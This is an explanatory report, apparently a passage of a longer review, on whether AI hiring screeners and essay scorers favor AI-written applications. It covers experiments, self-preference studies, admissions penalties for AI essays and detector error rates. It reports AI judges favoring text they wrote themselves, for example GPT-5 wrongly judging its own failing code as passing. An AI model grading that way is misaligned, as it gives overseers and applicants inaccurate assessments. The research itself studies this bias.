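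The version of the study published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 added films as a third kind of item. Yu and colleagues responded with a published letter on the broader implications for decision-making systems, and Laurito's team replied on datasets, human judges and future directions for measuring the bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which cites both the letter and the reply, re-analyzed the study's data and detected no extra preference for a model's own text.

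The human judges are a weak point. They were research assistants, not shoppers, they made few judgments, and the team described the exercise as preliminary. For hiring, the natural comparison would be between the screener and experienced recruiters who read the same applications and answer the same question. Neither Laurito's assistants nor Xu's paid annotators are a close substitute for such recruiters.

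### Newer models and complete applications

The résumé experiment used models from around 2024, so its results don't show whether the preference is stronger or weaker in the much newer models employers can now choose. The larger models in the experiment had stronger preferences, which is a reason not to assume that the preference will disappear as models improve. But this trend comes from nine models, and size is only one of many things that change between model generations.

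Most research from 2026 addresses other questions. Pagan and colleagues tested newer screeners and found that differences between cover letters by different models mattered less once the screener could also see the CV, but all of their letters were AI-written. Seeing the CV seems likely to also weaken a preference for AI-written text over unassisted text, since a full application gives the screener much more to judge than one paragraph. If so, a shortlist simulation that shows only summaries exaggerates the penalty in real hiring. The pairwise experiment used complete résumés, but the two in each pair differed only in the summary, so no other difference could affect the decision. Testing this directly would require complete résumés from different applicants.

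Chen and Xiao (2026) controlled the facts more tightly in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some qualified, some borderline and some underqualified. Each candidate's résumé came in five forms: a standard version with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one polished by AI, and one with the garbled layout that results from converting a file. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill, and 505 of the 510 versions passed.

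The screeners scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B recognized the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its decisions changed with the presentation.

This is good evidence that wording and layout can affect a screener even when the facts stay the same. It is weaker evidence of a penalty for unassisted writing, because both candidates in each comparison received the same treatment, so nobody with a plain résumé was compared with somebody who had a polished one. Some comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a tiny change in either score can alter the result. In a breakdown for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, AI-polished prose changed 40% of decisions, while garbled layout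 changed 47%. The screeners were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to the larger commercial models that an employer might buy.

AI models seem to have no preference for AI-written text in at least one kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models chose between human-written and AI-written literary passages. Without labels, they chose the AI-written passage 49.5% of the time. When a label correctly credited it to "an award-winning AI", the figure fell to 41%, and when the label falsely credited a human, it rose to 60.6%. Neutral labels produced nearly the same pattern.

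The literary test can be reconciled with the hiring results in at least two ways. Literary authors may be harder to beat than job seekers, most of whom don't write for a living. Or models may especially favor the smooth, confident register of professional self-description, which counts for less in fiction. The effect of the labels may also matter to employers that ask applicants to disclose AI use, because a screening model that sees the disclosure might mark down text it would otherwise have preferred. The literary test makes this plausible, but hiring experiments would have to confirm it.

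### Screeners in use

A commercial product can produce different results from a bare language model tested in an experiment, because the vendor writes its own instructions, may combine several models, and usually supplies a job description. Xu's team, for instance, reduced the bias considerably just by telling the screener to disregard who had written the résumé.

*Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, provides the most direct evidence from commercial products. It tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. In Xu's main experiment, the AI-written summaries may have won partly because they highlighted more relevant facts. Extra content is a much less likely explanation for Privacy International's result, because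 the AI-written CVs were missing facts.

Privacy International also found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. In any single comparison, a higher score for the AI-written CV could therefore be partly luck, and measuring the size of the preference would require scoring each version repeatedly. The platforms explained little or nothing about how they scored CVs, so an applicant or employer could not have worked out from the score alone why a CV received it.

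The size of a score difference would not answer the question either, because a point means different things on different screeners. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. Even if two systems used the same pass mark, a few extra points for polish could change the outcome on one but not the other.

The press has started to report cases from individual employers. In October 2026, *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) said the signs were that it does, and called one law firm's experience "revealing". On the same day, *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* (Clark, 2026) described such a bias as a new danger in the "hiring arms race". The law firm's experience can alert other employers to the problem, but like the Swiss figures on interview invitations,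 it is weak evidence of cause because it does not isolate the effect of the writing. To do that, the firm would have to run AI-written and human-written versions of the same person's application through its screener.

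## Does it matter which AI tool the applicant used?

In the experiments so far, most screeners favor AI-written text whichever model wrote it, and each model's extra preference for its own writing is small or uncertain. The tool still matters, because screeners tend to rate the same models' applications higher than others, with small models that run on a laptop rated lowest.

If AI screeners prefer AI-written text in general, applicants can satisfy that preference with a free chatbot. But if screeners favor text from the most capable models, the price of access to those models becomes the "gate tax" that Laurito and colleagues warn about.

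### One taste or many

The main résumé experiment in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* can't separate self-preference from a tendency, shared by many models, to favor AI-written text regardless of which model wrote it. Each screening model compared job seekers' summaries only with its own, so GPT-4o's strong preference for its own summaries could be a preference for any competent AI-written summary.

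In the same paper, three of the models also chose between their own summaries and a rival model's. The table shows how often each picked its own, before adjusting for quality. These figures are calculated from the differences in selection rates that Xu's team reported.

| Screener | Rival writer | Screener chose its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 64% |
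| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 31% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 51% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 47% |

DeepSeek-V3's summaries won all four of their match-ups, including the two in which GPT-4o and LLaMA judged them against their own. The models seem to have shared a ranking with DeepSeek-V3 at the top, with self-preference playing a smaller part in particular models. After the researchers controlled for measurable features of the text, DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own summaries, but only about 58% of the time against LLaMA and about 56% against GPT-4o.

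A proper separation requires several models to judge one another's text against the same human-written text. Laurito's experiment on products, paper abstracts and films did this with five models, each of which both wrote and chose. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Dmitrij Žatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 recorded choices and fitted an additive model to each of the three sets:

*y*(*i*, *j*) = μ + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + γ·[*i* = *j*] + error

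Here *y*(*i*, *j*) is how often screener *j* chose writer *i*'s text over the human-written text, and μ is the overall average. The term *a*(*i*) measures the tendency of all screeners to choose writer *i*'s text, and *b*(*j*) measures screener *j*'s tendency to choose AI-written text from any source. The bracket equals one when the screener and the writer are the same model and zero otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for a model's own text. If GPT-4 chooses its own product descriptions 90% of the time and the other screeners choose them about as often, *a* accounts for that 90% and γ is near zero.

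Žatuchin found that screeners had almost no extra preference for text from their own model. For products, they chose their own model's text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. For abstracts, they chose their own model's text slightly less often (60.5% against 61.5%). The gap was largest for films (67.4% against 62.0%). Across all three, the extra preference, γ, was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To check whether chance could produce a γ this large, Žatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning screeners to writers as their "own" model, and 17 gave a γ at least as large as the true one.

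The shared preference was far larger than any extra preference for a model's own text. All five screeners chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. An extra preference of five points would very probably have shown up in the pooled data, but the experiment was too small to rule out a preference of two or three points.

Llama 3.1-70B favored its own product descriptions over other models' by only about two points after Žatuchin removed the cases decided by the order of the two options. This position bias could in principle have hidden self-preference, because Llama followed the order in 72% of cases when judging its own descriptions, against 26% for other models' descriptions. The bias lowered its measured preference for its own text from 83% to 63%.

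Žatuchin declares a business interest in the answer. He runs Rankfor.AI, which measures how AI systems describe brands and sells the results. A company advising brands would want to know whether one style of text suits every system. The data are public, so other researchers can check the work, and the rebuilt figures match the published ones. A bigger limitation is that the five models date from 2024 or earlier and none of the texts was a job application.

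A shared preference also doesn't make all tools equal. The same five screeners chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions between 55% and 76% of the time, much less often than they chose GPT-4's. An applicant using GPT-3.5 would have lost much of the advantage, even though no screener was favoring its own writing.

### Why a model might favor AI-written text

One proposed mechanism is self-recognition, in which a model implicitly identifies a text as its own and rates it more highly. Xu's team consider this plausible because earlier studies found that models that were better at identifying their own text also favored it more. Bias fell when they told screeners to disregard authorship, which fits this explanation. But the same instruction told screeners to focus only on the quality of the content, which might also weaken a general preference for polished writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written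 Text* also cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

Another possibility is that models favor text they can easily predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested favored lower-perplexity answers, whether or not the answers were their own. This could explain a shared preference, since models trained on similar material can probably predict much of each other's writing.

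Predictability seems to be only part of the explanation, though. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judging model on pairs of answers in the same or different languages and found only a modest correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between perplexity and preference. The model's choices also depended on the answers' language, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

AI-written text may also be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. The unjustified preference persisted especially on questions the judging model had answered badly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also corrects for quality, on tasks without a single right answer, by comparing a judge's scores for its own text with independent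 "gold" judgments. It identifies writing style as one influence on the remaining bias. According to Žatuchin's review, rewriting both answers in one style reduced that bias by a third to a half.

The effect on applicants depends on why the employer's model favors AI-written text. If it favors text it recognizes as its own, only people who use the same model would benefit. If it favors predictable text, users of many ordinary chatbots would benefit, and someone whose phrasing is unusual but clear might be penalized. If the AI-written text is better because it makes the relevant facts easier to find, the employer has a reason to prefer it, though applicants with weak tools would still be at a disadvantage.

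### Why estimates of self-preference have shrunk

A judge that wrongly chooses its own answer may not be favoring itself. A model that couldn't solve a math problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it will fairly often pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the other model's answer just as often, its errors don't depend on who wrote the answer.

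Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded the control, and about half of the earlier positive results lost statistical significance. On a set of math problems, for example, Llama-3.2-3B's apparent preference for its own wrong answers fell from 30.6% to slightly below zero, while that of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. They conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier studies overstated it and often misidentified which models show it most strongly.

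The equivalent control in hiring would be to replace GPT-4o's summary with DeepSeek-V3's and ask GPT-4o to compare it with the job seeker's. If GPT-4o chose the AI-written summary just as often, its preference would not be specific to its own writing, but the applicant who wrote without AI would be no better off. This control would correct the estimate of self-preference but would not measure the size of the penalty for unassisted text.

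Some newer models still show strong self-preference on some tasks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether text and code met individual requirements that software could check exactly. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that it had passed in 38% of cases if GPT-5 had written the code, and in about 2% if an unrelated model had. The gap stayed large among items of similar difficulty. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about four points out of 100, while the two Llama models were less generous to their own answers than to other models'.

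On the coding task, the judges that Pombal and colleagues could test were more lenient toward their own code only when they identified it as theirs. Self-preference was higher for longer code but had no consistent relationship with perplexity. This supports self-recognition over predictability as the explanation for self-preference in code, although the same comparison on the instruction-following task showed only a slight difference.

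Pombal's team found significantly more self-preference when a model compared two texts directly than when it scored each one or used a checklist. Xu's résumé experiment used direct comparisons, so it may overstate self-preference in screeners that score applications one at a time.

### Cover letters by eleven models

Pagan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an applicant's tool affects screening. They chose ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and matched fifty real CVs to each. Eleven models each wrote a letter of 350 to 400 words for every candidate, 5,500 letters in total, and were told to leave out anything they were unsure of. Nine were commercial models accessed over the internet, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, were small enough to run on a laptop.

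The nine hosted models also screened the candidates, scoring them from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. They scored each input four times. There were 18,000 evaluations of CVs alone and 198,000 in each of the other two conditions, for a total of 414,000. Because every model wrote for the same candidates, a consistent difference between writers could not come from one of them having better applicants.

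The table shows five of the eleven writers. The middle column gives the average score of a writer's letters relative to each screener's average, when the screener saw only the letter. The last column shows how often the writer's letter beat another writer's letter for the same candidate when the screener also saw the CV, with ties counting as half a win.

| Writer | Score difference, letter only | Win rate, letter and CV |
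|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.19 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −0.26 | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.53 | 36% |

The two small local models ranked last once the CV was visible. The differences between writing models became much smaller, with the best one's advantage falling from 0.45 to 0.12 points. Screeners still ranked the candidates very similarly, but the correlation between their rankings of the writing models fell from 0.63 to 0.27. An applicant could therefore be fairly confident that avoiding Llama-3.1-8B would help, but much less confident about which hosted model to choose.

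Some screeners slightly favored letters they had written themselves. When they could also see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But these three models' letters also scored above average across all nine screeners. Subtracting that shared advantage, as in Žatuchin's model, leaves about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no advantage.

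To test whether such small differences could change who gets through, Pagan and colleagues had each screener rank the fifty candidates by CV and treated the top 25 as strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters written by one model and the others letters written by another, and counted how many strong candidates dropped out of the top 25. Even when everyone used the same model, some dropped out, and this noise floor averaged about 8%, or two of the 25.

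In the worst pairing, the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. That displaced 7.3% of the strong candidates, or 1.8 of the 25, on top of those displaced by noise. For particular screeners and pairings, the extra loss reached 12.8%, or about three candidates. These are extreme cases, because in a real applicant pool strong candidates wouldn't all use the worst tool while weaker ones all used one of the best. But the noise also hurts applicants, and its effect was about as large as that of the worst pairing.

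### The style behind the ranking

Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of the letters and estimated how each related to the scores when screeners were given only the letter. Similarity to the job advertisement had the most weight, nearly three times that of the next feature, ease of reading. All nine screeners also gave higher scores to letters that were longer, used longer words or had a more assertive tone, and lower scores to letters split into more paragraphs.

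Differences in how the tools write help explain their results. GPT-4o-mini's letters resembled the advertisement more than any other writer's, and they ranked second when screeners saw only the letter. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest letters, averaging 288 words despite the instruction to write at least 350. When screeners also saw the CV, similarity to the CV mattered as much as similarity to the advertisement, and GPT-4o-mini's advantage disappeared.

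The measured text features accounted for nearly all the variation in scores between writers, leaving little to be explained by a hidden signature that screeners might be detecting. The job, the screener's usual strictness and its assessment of the CV explained 90.6% of the variation in scores when the CV was visible. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 91.1%, and adding the text features instead raised it to 91.0%.

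Some of these features reflect more than polish. A letter can resemble the job advertisement because it copies the employer's phrases or because it selects the most relevant parts of the candidate's history, and employers have good reason to reward that selection. Letters for well-matched candidates also resemble the advertisement more, so part of the association may reflect the candidate rather than the style. An experiment that changed one feature at a time while keeping the facts fixed would show which changes raise the score.

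### What paying for a tool buys

Pagan and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that people who can't pay for AI are at a disadvantage. It uses two 8-billion-parameter local models to represent applicants without a paid subscription. But these applicants can also use free chatbots, which run on the provider's computers and can be much larger. The experiment doesn't include a free chatbot as such, so it can't show how much a typical non-paying applicant loses. It also can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its size.

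The results suggest that paying for a more expensive hosted model may not help much. The three writers with the highest average scores were all lightweight "mini" or "flash" models, ahead of the larger flagships GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether or not screeners also saw the CV. If free chatbots run on models similar to the lightweight ones, someone who doesn't pay could lose little or nothing. The gap in this experiment was mainly between very small models and all the others, so a gate tax would fall mainly on people who can't use a hosted model at all.

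All the letters were AI-written, so Llama-3.1-8B's last place doesn't mean that applicants should avoid a weak tool. Its letter might still score higher than one the applicant wrote alone. Based on earlier studies of AI-written and human-written text, Pagan's team expect people who use no AI to face a larger gap than those who use a weak model. That seems likely when the screener sees only a short summary, but nobody has compared an unassisted letter with one by a small model when the screener also has the CV.

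## Admissions essays and the human penalty for AI writing

The readers in the hiring experiments were mostly language models, but people still make most university admissions decisions. In the best study of how they treat AI writing, applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants who did not, the opposite of the pattern in the hiring experiments.

### A program that banned AI

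In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel analyzed 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's program in public policy. The applications span six admissions cycles from 2020 to 2025, three before ChatGPT could have affected the essays and three after. Each applicant submitted at least five essays.

Many applicants used AI despite the ban. GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for an average of 0.8% of applicants in the three earlier cycles, then for 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. The 2025 share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. AI use did not vary with scores on the verbal section of the GRE, an entrance exam, so AI use was not concentrated among weaker applicants.

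The 56% figure depends on the detector and the threshold. Pangram, a rival detector, put the 2025 share at 46%. GPTZero's figure rises to 72% when it includes essays confidently classed as a mixture of human and AI writing.

The essays also got better. A language model graded each one on grammar, style, clarity, response to the question, voice, commitment to public service and leadership. The researchers weighted the seven grades to match admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible, and the combined score correlated at 0.70 with those ratings. Quality rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025 international applicants had gained about twice as much as domestic ones on these three measures. The content improved less, and some of that improvement began before ChatGPT.

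### How large the penalty is

In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each additional AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants, and after adjusting for them, Isley and colleagues estimate a penalty of 1.5 percentage points per essay. Applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays, so their average penalty was about 3.5 points. The researchers left out 2025 because the program overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

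The adjustment uses a method called double machine learning. One model predicts how many AI-written essays an applicant will submit, based on about 400 facts about the applicant, such as grades, test scores, work history and the strength of their recommendations. A second model uses the same facts to predict the chance of admission. Each prediction comes from models trained on other applicants. The researchers then look at what the predictions missed:

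θ = Σ(*D* − *D̂*)(*Y* − *Ŷ*) / Σ(*D* − *D̂*)²

Here *D* is the number of AI-written essays, *Y* is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for the rest, and the hats mark predictions. The result, θ, is the change in the chance of admission for each AI-written essay beyond the number predicted. Suppose the models expect a group of applicants to submit one AI-written essay each and to have a 30% chance of admission. If they actually submit three each, a penalty of 1.5 percentage points per extra essay lowers their chance to about 27%.

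This adjustment is more thorough than most studies of this kind can make, because the researchers had everything the officers saw. But turning a file into 400 numbers loses information. An applicant in a hurry might rely on AI and also describe their plans vaguely, and an officer who rejected them for the vague plans would appear to be penalizing AI. Isley's team acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden differences. The measured differences account for about four-fifths of the raw gap, so an unmeasured difference would not have to be large to account for the rest. The estimate is also statistically uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.7 points.

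When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical user. This estimate compares applicants whose essays were about equally good, so it excludes whatever applicants gained from better prose, which the lower estimate includes. Officers therefore seem to reward polish and penalize AI use, with the penalty outweighing the reward. The 2.6-point figure is less reliable as a causal estimate, though, because AI use changes essay quality, and adjusting for a consequence of AI use can distort the comparison.

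### What admissions officers notice

The program did not run essays through a detector or systematically enforce its ban, so officers could have penalized AI writing only if they noticed it. To test whether they could, Isley and colleagues selected 100 past essays on the same question, half classed by GPTZero as human-written and half as AI-written, from applicants with similar records. Four of the program's officers read all 100, and a fifth read 60. They rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales.

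The officers' suspicion ratings had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70. This means a randomly chosen AI-written essay would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen human-written one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50% and perfect detection 100%. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating, so the others probably did better than the overall figure.

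Officers' quality ratings fell by about 0.11 points with each step up the scale of suspected AI use, after adjusting for the language model's assessment and the applicant's background. The drop was steepest for essays they considered "very likely AI". After accounting for suspicion, GPTZero's classification of an essay as AI-written made no detectable difference to its rating.

Applicants who wrote every word themselves can also be penalized on suspicion of using AI. Of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written, about 32% were human-written according to GPTZero, in a sample where half of all essays were AI-written. GPTZero classed 29% of essays in the 2025 applications as AI-written. If officers made errors at the same rates there, roughly half of the essays they suspected would be human-written.

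However, the experiment can't show that suspicion caused the low ratings, because an officer may first find an essay bland and then conclude that a chatbot wrote it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,200 admissions essays in which each additional human-written essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. An AI-written essay that seems good on its own may look much weaker to someone who has read many similar ones that week.

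People don't always mark AI writing down. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, medical faculty rated AI-written letters for residency applicants 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.29 for letters by people. The AI-written letters scored almost the same for weaker students (4.17) as for stronger ones (4.13), while the human-written letters scored lower for weaker students (2.85) than for stronger ones (3.63). The AI-written letters may have done well because recommendation letters are more formulaic than personal essays and readers don't look to them for the applicant's own voice.

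### Universities that score essays with AI

In September 2026 the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, to find out how widely colleges use AI in admissions and how they check that it treats applicants impartially. He wrote that some colleges are reportedly using AI to make final admissions decisions or considering it.

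At Virginia Tech, a human reader and a language model both score each admissions essay. The model's score is used only to confirm the human one, according to the university's *FAQs* (2025). When two people scored each essay, a third reviewed it if their scores differed by more than four points out of 12. The university lowered that threshold to two points when it introduced the model. It says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs give no results.

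The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) reported that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had been scoring essays with a program called Project Essay Grade since 2019. The vendor, Measurement Incorporated, trained the program on scores from the admissions office's strongest evaluators. It grades essays from one to four on mechanics, complexity and grammar. Officers can override the grade, and the university says it doesn't use the grades to eliminate applicants in a first round.

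The university wanted its readers to concentrate on content, and separating the two tasks makes it clearer what the grade means. But the program grades the qualities that improved most after ChatGPT's release. An applicant who has a chatbot correct an essay will probably score higher, whether or not the program favors AI-written text as such.

Stony Brook University's enrollment office told Gecker that it was trying out AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which would point officers to facts such as a serious illness or a parent's death. A summary could reduce the effect of polished writing because the officer gets the facts without the applicant's wording. But it could increase that effect if the summary leaves out facts that the applicant expressed badly.

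The National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide in fall 2025, urging colleges to use AI in line with values such as transparency and fairness. This guidance is much less specific than Virginia Tech's two-point rule.

No published study appears to have tested whether any university's essay scorer favors AI-written essays. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) audited how language models make admissions decisions but left out essays and recommended that later studies include them.

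The closest evidence comes from models that score other kinds of essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites a 2025 study by Bevilacqua and colleagues in which scorers based on language models tended to rate GPT-written text above human writing. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group, which found that two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, might favor AI-written essays because the style was familiar to them.

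*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* ran an experiment in which GPT-5-mini revised 1,375 school essays under three different instructions and GPT-5 graded the results. AI revision raised the grades, but the higher grades may have been deserved, because GPT-5-mini was free to improve the arguments as well as the wording.

The language model that graded essays for Isley and colleagues also rated the AI-written ones higher on average. Among essays with the same combined grade and the same level of suspicion, officers rated AI-written and human-written essays about equally, so there is no sign that the model overrated AI-written text. However, the researchers had weighted the model's grades to match the officers' judgment, and a university's scorer may not match it as well.

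Some AI scorers also seem to penalize unassisted writing by people whose first language isn't English. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave essays lower grades for informal or non-native phrasing, but similar phrasing had little effect on their grades for math answers. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a model scored essays from the TOEFL, an English exam. Among writers in the same proficiency band, it gave those from East Asian language backgrounds lower scores than those from European ones. The model may be biased, or the East Asian group may have written slightly worse essays within each band, and it would take finer-grained human scores to tell which.

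### Why the order of readers matters

If AI admissions scorers prefer AI-written text, as most AI hiring screeners do, they would raise the chances of applicants who use AI, while human admissions officers would lower them. The net effect would depend on who reads the essays first and how the scores are used.

Suppose a college has a model score every essay and passes only the top half to admissions officers. Applicants who wrote plain essays themselves are more likely to be cut before an officer reads their work. The officers may then mark down some of the AI-written essays that remain, but that doesn't bring back anyone the model removed. If officers make the first cut instead, the applicants most at risk are those whose essays sound like a chatbot's, even if the model would have scored them highly.

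At Virginia Tech, an admissions officer and an AI model score essays in parallel. If the officer takes 1.5 points off an essay that seems AI-written and the model adds a point for polish, two scores that would have agreed are now 2.5 points apart, and the two-point rule sends the essay to a second person. Some AI-written essays would therefore get an extra human reader.

A college could also average the two scores. The opposing preferences might then cancel out across all applicants, but not for each applicant. A skilled AI user whose essay arouses no suspicion would get a higher score from the model and lose nothing with the officer. An applicant who writes in halting English without AI would get a lower score from the model, and the officer's score might not make up the difference.

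Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reported that low-income applicants to one selective college were more likely to submit AI essays. The human penalty may therefore also fall on people the access argument is meant to help.

### Whose writing AI essays resemble

A preference for AI-written text could also favor applicants who never use AI but already write in a similar style. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee et al., 2024) compared more than 150,000 essays by applicants to the University of California and a private engineering school with over 25,000 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on the same questions. It measured style with a program that counts punctuation and types of words, such as verbs.

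The AI-written essays varied less than the human ones. Overall, they most resembled essays by male applicants with more social privilege, such as those with college-educated parents or from better-off neighborhoods. The gender result is less certain than the class result. On the features where men and women differed most, the AI essays were closer to the men's, but this tended to reverse among public school applicants and when the researchers analyzed several features together.

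*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) trained classifiers to guess an applicant's background from an essay, then gave them AI-written essays. Depending on the model that wrote the essays, the classifiers attributed 74% to 90% of them to applicants with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had such parents. They also attributed most of the AI essays to private school applicants, though 85% of the real applicants had attended public schools. But the essays that seemed to come from privileged applicants did not always seem to come from strong students. The classifiers guessed that most essays by GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small came from students with below-median grades.

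*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by eight models with those of 30,000 applicants. It found that stating an applicant's identity in the prompt barely brought the models' style closer to that of people who share that identity.

These studies measure how closely essays resemble AI-written text, not how the essays are scored. If a scorer rewards that style, an unassisted applicant with college-educated parents would probably be penalized less than one whose parents didn't go to college. An audit that only compared AI users with non-users would miss this difference. With human readers, the same resemblance could be a disadvantage, because an admissions officer might mistake the first applicant's own prose for a chatbot's.

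### When AI detectors are wrong

Software that detects AI writing can also wrongly flag essays that people wrote themselves. In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that such detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues found no such bias in essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, when any flagged essay was almost certainly a false positive. International applicants were no more likely than domestic ones to be wrongly flagged, and neither were people who had taken an English exam such as the TOEFL.

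Both findings can be right. The newer test used recent versions of the detectors, and applicants to a competitive master's program in English probably write the language better than most learners. The newer test therefore doesn't show that detectors are safe for applicants with weaker English.

The error rate also depends heavily on which results a college acts on. The table shows the share of applicants in the three cycles before ChatGPT who had at least one essay wrongly flagged.

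| What counts as AI writing | Applicants wrongly flagged, by year |
|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI written", high confidence | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% to 11.9% |

A college that acted on every "mixed" label would wrongly accuse at least one in 22 honest applicants. Even at an error rate of 0.8%, a college with 50,000 honest applicants would wrongly flag 400 of them. But removing the detector doesn't end false accusations, since officers relying on their own judgment made far more mistakes than either detector did at its strict setting.

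In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants whose parents didn't go to college, asks admissions offices to disclose their policies and procedures for detecting AI. Disclosure would be especially useful at colleges that allow AI for proofreading. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human writing that AI has rewritten, so an applicant who accepts too many of a chatbot's corrections could be flagged for help they thought the college allowed.

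## Grant applications and loan requests

Researchers applying for grants mostly face human readers, as university applicants do, but AI writing does not seem to hurt them in the same way. In the best study so far, proposals with more AI involvement did better at one US agency and about the same at another. A few funders also use AI to decide which proposals get a full review. There is very little research on how a borrower's own writing affects an AI's lending decision.

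### Success rates at two US agencies

Funders normally keep rejected proposals confidential, which makes it hard to study who gets rejected. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained both funded and unfunded proposals from two large US research universities. About 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025.

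Qian's team had GPT-3.5 rewrite grant abstracts from 2021 and measured how the wording changed. They used these changes to estimate α, the share of sentences in a later abstract that a language model had written or altered. From 2023 on, the estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one at roughly 10% to 15%.

They then fitted a regression to the proposals from 2023 to 2025:

*F* = β·α + investigator + field + year + δ·(amount requested) + error

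*F* is 1 if the agency funded the proposal and 0 otherwise. The investigator term controls for whatever stays constant about a scientist, such as ability or usual style. β therefore shows whether the same person is more likely to win funding with proposals that show more AI involvement.

At NIH, the chance of funding was about four percentage points higher for applications at the 75th percentile of AI involvement than for those at the 25th. At NSF, AI involvement had no statistically significant association with funding, but the sample was less than half as large, so a small association would have been harder to detect.

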